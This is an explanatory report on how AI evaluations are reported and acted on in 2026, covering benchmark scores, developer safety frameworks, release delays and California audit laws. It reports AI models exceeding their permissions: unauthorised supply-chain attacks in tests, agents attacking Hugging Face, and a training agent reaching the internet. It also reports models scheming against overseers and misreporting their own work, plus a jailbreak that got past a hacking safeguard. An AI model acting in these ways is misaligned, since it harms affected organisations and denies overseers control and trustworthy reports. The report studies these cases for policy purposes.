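A model's absence from METR's chart shouldn't reassure anyone. In a copy of the page from September 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as models without a published horizon, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Since May, the chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A newspaper that redraws the chart without this notice makes the highest measurements look more reliable than METR considers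 them.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires a model to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, published both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under its standard set-up, every model gets the same minimal software and must decide which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098. The other set-up used memory features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. With these, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%.

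OpenAI put the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph and described the set-up in a footnote. The same row of its results table gave 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that score came from the standard set-up, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The comparison spread widely, and The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated it without mentioning that the set-ups differed. It had also reported that Astra had reached "human parity" on the benchmark, a claim that depended on OpenAI's memory features too.

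OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

Some same-day coverage was careful. Buntz (2026) put both results in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The programmer Simon Willison also reported both, with their costs.

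Both scores are valid. Someone comparing models should use 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on 7.8%. Someone building a product may care more about 99.9%, since any developer can use the memory features. But a similar change can greatly raise a rival's score. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level when run with software built by Nvidia. Much of the gap between Astra's 99.9% and Opus 5's 30.2% in OpenAI's table may therefore come from the software around the models.

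Some of OpenAI's other figures changed after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The mathematics score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's table has 98.6% for Astra at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% two settings lower, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best result.

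OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured Anthropic. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal but wanted companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Without such a notice, an article that quoted the post accurately could be out of date by the evening.

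### How buyers and users respond to scores

Professionals who use benchmarks appear to be more cautious about scores than the headlines are. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy et al., 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. They generally treated scores as a sign of which model was better. Researchers were fairly content to measure progress this way, but people working on products and policy often found the scores inadequate for real decisions. Hardy and colleagues conclude that a score of 80 is better than 70, but that the difference helps a buyer only if the benchmark resembles the intended use, and that even an ideal benchmark can't replace human evaluation.

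Nineteen interviews can't show how common these views are, and the participants knew far more about benchmarks than most newspaper readers do. Members of the public may respond more strongly to a simple label. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased their trust in it and their willingness to use it. The effect was larger when the stakes were higher, so a badly designed label could mislead people most where a mistake would do them the most harm. But the cases were hypothetical, and people might behave differently when spending their own money.

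### What publicity has achieved

Publicity also brings test results to people who can act on them. AISI's demonstrations at Bletchley were deliberately simple. AISI says they were meant to show policymakers and others what current models could do, and "not to present robust evaluations research". Few ministers would read a technical report on AI agents, but many can understand a demonstration in which a program lies to its manager. AISI also says its evaluations give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene.

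Officials have responded to at least one widely reported failure during testing. The Next Web reported that 15 state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence after the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a cyber evaluation. But they were responding to an attack on a real company, and a high score in a contained test might not have had the same effect.

Press attention can also improve how scores are reported. Forlini found the changes to OpenAI's figures by checking archived pages, and The Next Web publicly corrected its comparison. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labelled results from both set-ups on its leaderboard.

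### What an editor should ask for

Before running a story about an evaluation, an editor can ask the reporter for four things:

- *The test conditions.* These include the tools, safeguards, reasoning setting and number of attempts. If the story compares two models, did both take the test under the same conditions?
- *Who ran it.* The story should also say who paid, and whether the developer could remove anything from the report.
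- *What the result can't show.* A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, and a high one doesn't show how often the model will use it. Any uncertainty range belongs next to the figure.
- *What followed.* The developer may have delayed the release, added safeguards or changed nothing. If nobody had decided in advance what a bad score should lead to, readers should know that too.

A news report can cover a test's result, its limits and what the developer did next in a few sentences. A report on the 40 practice machines could read: "In a government institute's test, the model had its safeguards switched off and an hour to break into each of 40 test computers. It broke into 26. The test didn't cover email scams or show how often the public version would help a hacker. The developer released the model the following week without new safeguards."

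## Does a bad result change what the developer does?

A developer that releases a model able to break into 26 of the 40 practice machines may still be keeping its promises, depending on what it said it would do about such a score. Safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of ability. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted to prepare for risks that didn't exist yet but could emerge quickly. An if-then commitment let it promise strong protections for any model that could help make biological weapons, without having to build those protections while its models were little more than chatbots.

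### What makes a commitment bind

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if a model scores above 50% on the 40 machines, and the model scores 65%. Whether the promise holds depends on four things:

- *A stated threshold.* If the developer never named the figure of 50% and the test conditions, it can call 65% a moderate result.
- *A stated action.* A promise to "respond appropriately" might mean a new safeguard or an extra paragraph in the system card.
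- *Someone other than the developer who decides.* A company that judges its own score can rerun the test with a shorter time limit, or rewrite its policy so that the threshold is 70%.
- *A penalty.* If the company releases the model anyway, it has to lose something, such as a contract or the money for a fine.

Company frameworks usually set a threshold and an action to take if a model crosses it. But the developer nearly always decides for itself whether that has happened, and the main penalty for breaking the framework is bad publicity. California's SB 53 has begun to change this by letting the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, though the developer still writes it.

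### Seven models with worrying results

The table covers tests only, and leaves out what developers did after real incidents.

| Model | Finding | Consequence | Who ran the test | Who decided | Did law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | Could scheme against its overseers in some tests | None visible; OpenAI released it | Apollo Research | OpenAI | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Might help novices make biological weapons | Release with stricter safeguards | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | No |
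| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Very good at finding software flaws | Release to selected partners only | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | No |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Users could get round a safeguard against hacking | Withdrawal for almost three weeks, then a new safeguard | Amazon | US government | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Strong hacking ability | General release delayed until July | OpenAI | OpenAI, at the US government's request | No |
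| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | "Critical" hacking ability | Slower release; strongest cyber features for trusted testers only | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not directly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | October launch shelved | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |

OpenAI published Apollo Research's finding about o1 and released the model. It had rated the model's overall risk "medium", the highest rating its framework then allowed for release. The framework had no threshold for scheming, so it required no action in response to Apollo's result.

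With Claude Opus 4, an if-then commitment worked roughly as intended. Anthropic had named the danger and the precautions in advance. It wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the precautions anyway. Anthropic also says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Some other companies then introduced similar classifiers.

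Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview much more severely, apparently without any such commitment. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix their own security flaws. Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its policy two months earlier, so it seems to have decided this outside the policy. A company can therefore be more careful than its framework requires, but outsiders can't count on it to do so.

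GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a published threshold changing a release. On 7 August 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted before it was sure the model had reached the threshold, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead.

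### Whether an outside test has ever stopped a release

Some campaigners who want to stop funding evaluators believe that no outside evaluation has ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model before its release. The best-known challenge to that belief is the case of Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt the model to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

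The US government learned of the report, and on 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and that the government lifted its order on 30 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model.

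The order came three days after the release, so it doesn't strictly contradict the campaigners' claim. The GPT-5.6 case comes closer to refuting it. In late June, the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of partners before releasing it widely. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* attributes the request to worries about hacking and a wish to allow time for safety evaluations. The delay apparently wasn't a response to a bad result already reported by an outside tester. OpenAI agreed to the request but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

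The campaigners have a stronger case if they mean the specialist evaluators, because there is no clear public example of those evaluators' findings stopping a release. Britain's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes attacked even after testers had told it that anything not listed was off limits. OpenAI still released the model, with its safeguards on. AISI acknowledged that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, so the result wasn't clearly grounds for stopping the release. However, nobody had published an attack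 rate that would be.

Outside findings more often lead to repairs, as with the universal jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5.5. A repair can matter a good deal to the public, but it is much less of a burden on the developer than a missed launch, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a finding that it couldn't fix quickly.

### An order without a threshold

In the Fable 5 case, the government, not the developer, decided to suspend access, and its decision had legal force but no stated threshold. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). When Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, so the demonstration did not distinguish Fable 5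 from those models.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but outsiders can check its claim about weaker models, since many of those models are public. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first. With a scale like this, a government could say in advance which scores would lead to a recall.

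Anthropic objected to the procedure, but it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases under a statute with clear, technical criteria. *Fable's Return and Fallout* is more sceptical of government intervention and warns of regulatory capture that would let only a few models through. It agrees that any such process should be predictable.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, was more deceptive than its predecessor, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

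Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. She said OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it tended to do, whereas the restrictions on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra followed from what those models could do. Leicht had hoped that propensity tests would play a larger part in debates about losing control of AI, since they are less open to the objection that the tester asked the model to misbehave. The decision also looks more sincere than some others, because restricting a model for being too good at hacking also advertises its power, whereas few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work.

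Still, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", but didn't publicly say what the bar was. Reports also differ on whether OpenAI has abandoned the model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay, while Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI has scrapped the release. If OpenAI releases a revised version next year, outsiders won't know whether the model improved or OpenAI changed the bar. OpenAI also gave up less by holding the model back than it might have, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and still had a new flagship to sell.

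### Slowdowns after real incidents

Several of the largest slowdowns of 2026 followed real incidents, so they aren't evidence that companies act on test scores. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be training without internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the pause days before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a different model caused the incident.

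Tests and incidents sometimes overlap. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, as did break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models. But the developers were then responding to intrusions into real organisations rather than a bad score. Even a real intrusion doesn't guarantee prompt disclosure. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and Google disclosed it in September after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

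The incidents at OpenAI led the company to stop training, while most of the bad test results only affected who could use a finished model. A sceptic could conclude that companies respond much more strongly to harm than to warnings. The main evidence against this is OpenAI's decision in August to pause some internal work on GPT-6 Astra, which followed an internal evaluation. But the pause came less than three weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, which may have made the company much more willing to act.

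### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the precautions weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the old and new policies. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including its Level 3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons. But it turned some stronger future precautions, such as security good enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will now adopt such measures only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

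Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped and its rivals didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the precautions may also be impossible for one company to take alone. A RAND report on protecting models from theft, which Anthropic cites, describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would act as models became more dangerous, but it found them slow to move and more concerned with competitiveness than before.

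Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

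Critics took the change as a sign that Anthropic's promises don't bind it. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had let people think the pledge was firmer than it was. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The October 2024 version allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions. The footnotes showed that the pledge was conditional, but much of the public evidently hadn't read them.

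Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, due every three to six months, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain its reasons for going ahead. But they think a real pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release won't have the same effect. They add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

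Another argument for the change is that when crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a reason to find that its model hasn't crossed it. Anthropic weakened that incentive by making the consequence milder, but it could instead have kept the consequence and let an outside body decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says that well-established organisations for broad outside review don't exist yet. METR's access since October makes this a weaker excuse than it was in February.

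Reaching the new threshold for automated AI research has much milder consequences than the old policy imposed. A model reaches it by compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.0 then commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims that it calls non-binding. The old policy set an earlier threshold, at which Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. So even if Cotra was right in November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, version 3.0 did not require a pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July. Revisions can tighten or loosen a policy, so an official who relies on it needs to know which version is in force.

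Anthropic did slow down later that month, though no pledge required it to. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic could still wait after dropping the pledge, but Amodei could decide when, for how long, and what would count as enough progress.

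### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main rivals had already made their precautions partly conditional on what other developers did. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework to say that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. It also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

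Each clause is reasonable for a company that fears falling behind its competitors. Together, they mean that one careless competitor can give all three companies a reason to lower their standards. Barnes had hoped agreed precautions would prevent this, but they can only work if each company believes the others will follow them.

Other changes have made the rules stricter. OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before staff can use them internally, although OpenAI still grades the evaluation itself.

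### How much 2026 changed

Leicht's complaint that developers publish worrying results and release the models anyway no longer describes the industry well. All five of the 2026 models in the table launched late or in a limited form, had to be withdrawn, or didn't launch at all. But the table includes them for that reason. Developers released other models in 2026 without such limits, and nobody outside the companies knows how often developers did nothing about a bad internal result.

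The table also covers only two companies, and in most of the 2026 cases the developer both ran the test and made the decision. Developers who decide for themselves can reach opposite conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. Perhaps both were right, since their models and safeguards differed, but no outsider had the authority both to check and to overrule either company.

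The delays so far have lasted weeks or a few months. Delays of that length matter because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Amodei pointed out when he announced his delay. But no company has yet had to give up its lead because of a test result, and until one does, it will be hard to know how firmly any company would hold to a precaution that would set it back. No outside evaluator has yet stopped a release against the developer's wishes under a threshold that both sides knew in advance.

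A government that buys AI can create such a case on a small scale by writing the purchasing rule for the 40 practice machines into a contract that lets the agency refuse delivery. The developer could still sell the same model to everyone else.

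## Does the legal text let the rule be tightened later?

A purchasing contract runs out after a few years, and the agency can ask for more in the next one. Most statutes have no such renewal date. A testing law can still be tightened fairly easily if an agency already has the power to do it, or if a restrictive clause will lapse by itself. If tightening it requires a new statute, companies that prefer the old one only have to block a bill.

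### Clauses that freeze a rule and clauses that let it rise

| Clause | Usual effect | How it works | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Freezes the rule | Companies that passed the old test have a legal protection to defend | It gives them a reason to take a test that no law requires |
| Presumption of compliance | Freezes the rule, more weakly | Courts assume that a company that passed did enough, until somebody shows otherwise | Careful companies don't have to prove everything afresh in each lawsuit |
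| Pre-emption ceiling | Freezes the rule | Only Congress can go further | Companies follow one set of rules for a product they sell everywhere |
| Fixed private standard | Freezes the rule | The law names one edition of a test or standard | Companies know exactly what the law asks |
| Pre-emption floor | Lets the rule rise | States can go beyond the national minimum | Every state gets some protection, and some can experiment |
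| Expiry date | Depends on what expires | A clause lapses unless the legislature renews it | Legislators may accept for three years what they would refuse for good |
| Review duty | Lets the rule rise | An agency must look at the rule again, though it may leave it alone | It puts the question back on the agenda at little cost |
| Agency power to update | Lets the rule rise | Officials can change the test or threshold without a new statute | The test can keep up with the models |

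The effect of an expiry date depends on which clause it applies to. When a ceiling on how strict state laws can be expires, states can pass stricter ones, but when a duty to test expires, the required testing ends.

Fixed standards often get into law because a US federal agency that writes a private standard into a regulation has to name a particular edition. Later editions have no legal force until the agency amends the regulation. If a regulation named the 2026 edition of the test on the 40 practice machines, it would still require that edition in 2029, even if every current model scored 100%. Financial rules that relied on private credit ratings similarly depended on outside judgements.

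Clauses that let officials tighten a rule also have a drawback. A developer will spend less on passing a test if an official can replace it next year and remove the benefit of having passed. Legislators can reduce this problem by applying the new test only to models released after the change.

### SB 813 as a liability shield

California's SB 813 contained several of these clauses at various times. According to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for AI.

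Under that plan, the state's Attorney General would approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a defence against a lawsuit unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't hold either the company or the developer liable.

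The committee thought this would encourage companies not to look for dangers, since a company that never looked could hardly have caused harm intentionally. It also expected the certifying bodies to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies. The committee said that SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, would have created a floor, while SB 813 set a ceiling by asking developers to do just enough to keep their certificates.

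The 2025 bill left some room to tighten the rule later. The state's approval of a certifying body would last three years, and the Attorney General could withdraw it earlier if new technology had made the body's methods obsolete. But the Attorney General couldn't change a body's plan and had to approve at least one body. If the only applicant had a mediocre plan, the state would apparently have had to accept it.

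Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency, and that independent experts could revise their standards faster. The argument has some merit, because the same experts would see many companies' systems and learn from them. It supports letting experts write and update the tests, but it doesn't explain why passing one should prevent an injured person from suing. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already consider whether a defendant followed a good standard.

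In April 2025, McNerney agreed to weaken the protection to a rebuttable presumption of due care that covered only developers. In the driving-system example, the court would start by assuming that the developer had been careful. The family could overcome that assumption with evidence, and the company that ran the cars would have no special protection. The bill stalled in another committee the next month.

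### The commission that disappeared

SB 813 returned in January 2026 without the presumption. It instead proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety, and the Senate passed it 31 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

By July, the plan was for a seven-member commission to publish two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would show whether a system met state law, and an "advanced safety standard" would show whether it went substantially further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the Alliance for Secure AI, which liked having a standing body that could update its standards. The Alliance said technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

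The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and other fields to judge standards for all of them. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or would become rules in practice without going through the usual rulemaking procedures. That question was fair, because an agency that can tighten a test without a new statute has considerable power, and companies will want notice, a chance to comment, and a way to challenge the result in court.

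The June version required the commission to review its standards at least once a year. The committee changed this to "regularly" so that the commission wouldn't be in constant review as its standards multiplied. The change matters for later tightening because an outsider can point to a missed yearly deadline, but it is much harder to show that the commission has failed to review its standards "regularly".

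In August, legislators dropped the commission and both kinds of standard, and gave the remaining work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. The Assembly then passed the bill 67 to 6, no senator voted against the final version, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

### What an audit is worth under the signed law

The signed law requires the agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system. The state approves the auditors but doesn't certify AI models, and it has to announce on its website that publishing the criteria isn't an endorsement of any AI system. An auditor may accept payment at normal market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

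No developer has to hire one of these auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it counts as evidence but gives no immunity. In the driving system example, the developer could tell the court about its audit, and the family could reply that the audit was two years old or never covered driving at night.

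This is far weaker than what the 2025 bill offered, and it may add little to what a court would have done anyway. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit might also hurt the developer if it listed a fault that the developer then did not fix.

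Under the clause, audited companies would lose little if California later adopted a harder test. A developer that passed an old audit would lose some useful evidence but no legal protection. The agency must keep reviewing its criteria and revise them "as appropriate" for new technology and best practice, so it can raise the requirements for auditors without a new statute. But it can't make audits compulsory, because the law states that it doesn't require them.

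Pressure for more audits could also come from investors and insurers. The law firm advises investors to ask more questions when there is no audit record. If enough investors and insurers followed that advice, audits could become normal before any legislature required them. The quality of those audits would depend on the agency's criteria.

### Defining an audit before requiring one

A second law, AB 1405, regulates who may carry out audits. From January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California. A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists independence duties, such as not seeking a job with a company while auditing it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General.

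The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explained that the bill was meant partly to help the state identify reliable auditors in case a later law required audits. That fits the supporters' view that the practical work has to come before a legal duty.

Industry groups make a similar argument. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the Chamber of Commerce, the trade association TechNet and others called the system for auditing AI "virtually non-existent" and said auditors needed professional standards, a duty of confidentiality, and real consequences for misconduct. This is a good argument, because if a law required audits next month, some developers would probably hire the cheapest auditor, and a poor audit could give false reassurance.

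But the groups made the argument in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to create a register and rules of conduct for auditors. They could reasonably have thought its standards were too vague, and TechNet had objected that the bill's whistleblower protections duplicated existing law. Still, when someone argues that definitions must come first, an official should ask which definition they would support and when the duty to be audited would follow. Neither California law specifies when that duty would begin.

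California legislators had repeatedly removed audit duties from bills. One version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators cut that requirement before the bill passed. The Assembly committee found in July 2026 that the state had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, and thought the main reason was the lack of a framework for auditors. On 10 September, the day after he signed the two auditor laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The bills had moved through the legislature at the same time, so the register can't have led to the new duty. But legislators were evidently willing to require audits in one area while still setting up the profession.

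In March 2024, Anthropic expected that the law would eventually require outside testing, but wanted industry, government and academics to work out the details first. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, with power to block or reverse a release. Both statements, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes, give some support to the more charitable reading of Amodei's earlier Senate testimony, that he was saying law needs a working test. However, supporting compulsory testing in an essay is easier than supporting a particular bill, and Anthropic could expect to pass tests that smaller rivals would find expensive.

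Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom issued an executive order that moved the deadline for the criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. The law firm's summary gives two different dates in 2027 for opening the register. Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on stricter measures, including auditors stationed inside leading AI companies and a "kill switch" that the government could verify. The governor can speed up the agency by order, but requiring companies to admit auditors would probably take another statute.

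### The case for one national rule

A federal law could stop California from taking that next step. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

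Those figures cover state AI laws in general, so they are weak evidence about audits of the most powerful models. The better argument is that the world has few outside evaluators, and they would waste a lot of effort if each state made them audit the same model in a slightly different way. TechNet told the Assembly committee that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes, and that the requirements might be technically incompatible.

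States could avoid much of the duplication without a federal ceiling. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept, where practicable, reports that auditors prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. If other states did the same, one thorough audit could serve several of them. This wouldn't help where states required different things from an audit. A national rule would save companies the most in those cases, but states would also lose the most control over their own requirements.

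Many supporters of state laws also want a national law. When he signed the two bills, Newsom said the federal government must introduce "robust, national regulations", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The dispute is mainly about whether states could set stricter rules than the national law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

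### Three versions of the FRONTIER Act

The main attempt at a compromise comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They have published three versions of their plan, each with different rules on what states may do.

They released the first, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have had to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor would have had access to staff and unredacted records to check whether the developer had complied with the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. A federal centre would have set standards for the auditors and could have referred problems to the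 Attorney General.

The draft therefore offered a much stronger audit duty than any in California, but it would also have limited what states could require. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet for the safety of advanced AI, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The article also reports that the draft would have spared certain state laws, including the audit law that Illinois legislators had just passed.

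The three-year limit made the ceiling easier to accept. When it expired, states could legislate again unless Congress passed an extension, so it would be the companies that needed a new law. But three years is a long time in this field, where a test can stop giving reliable results within months.

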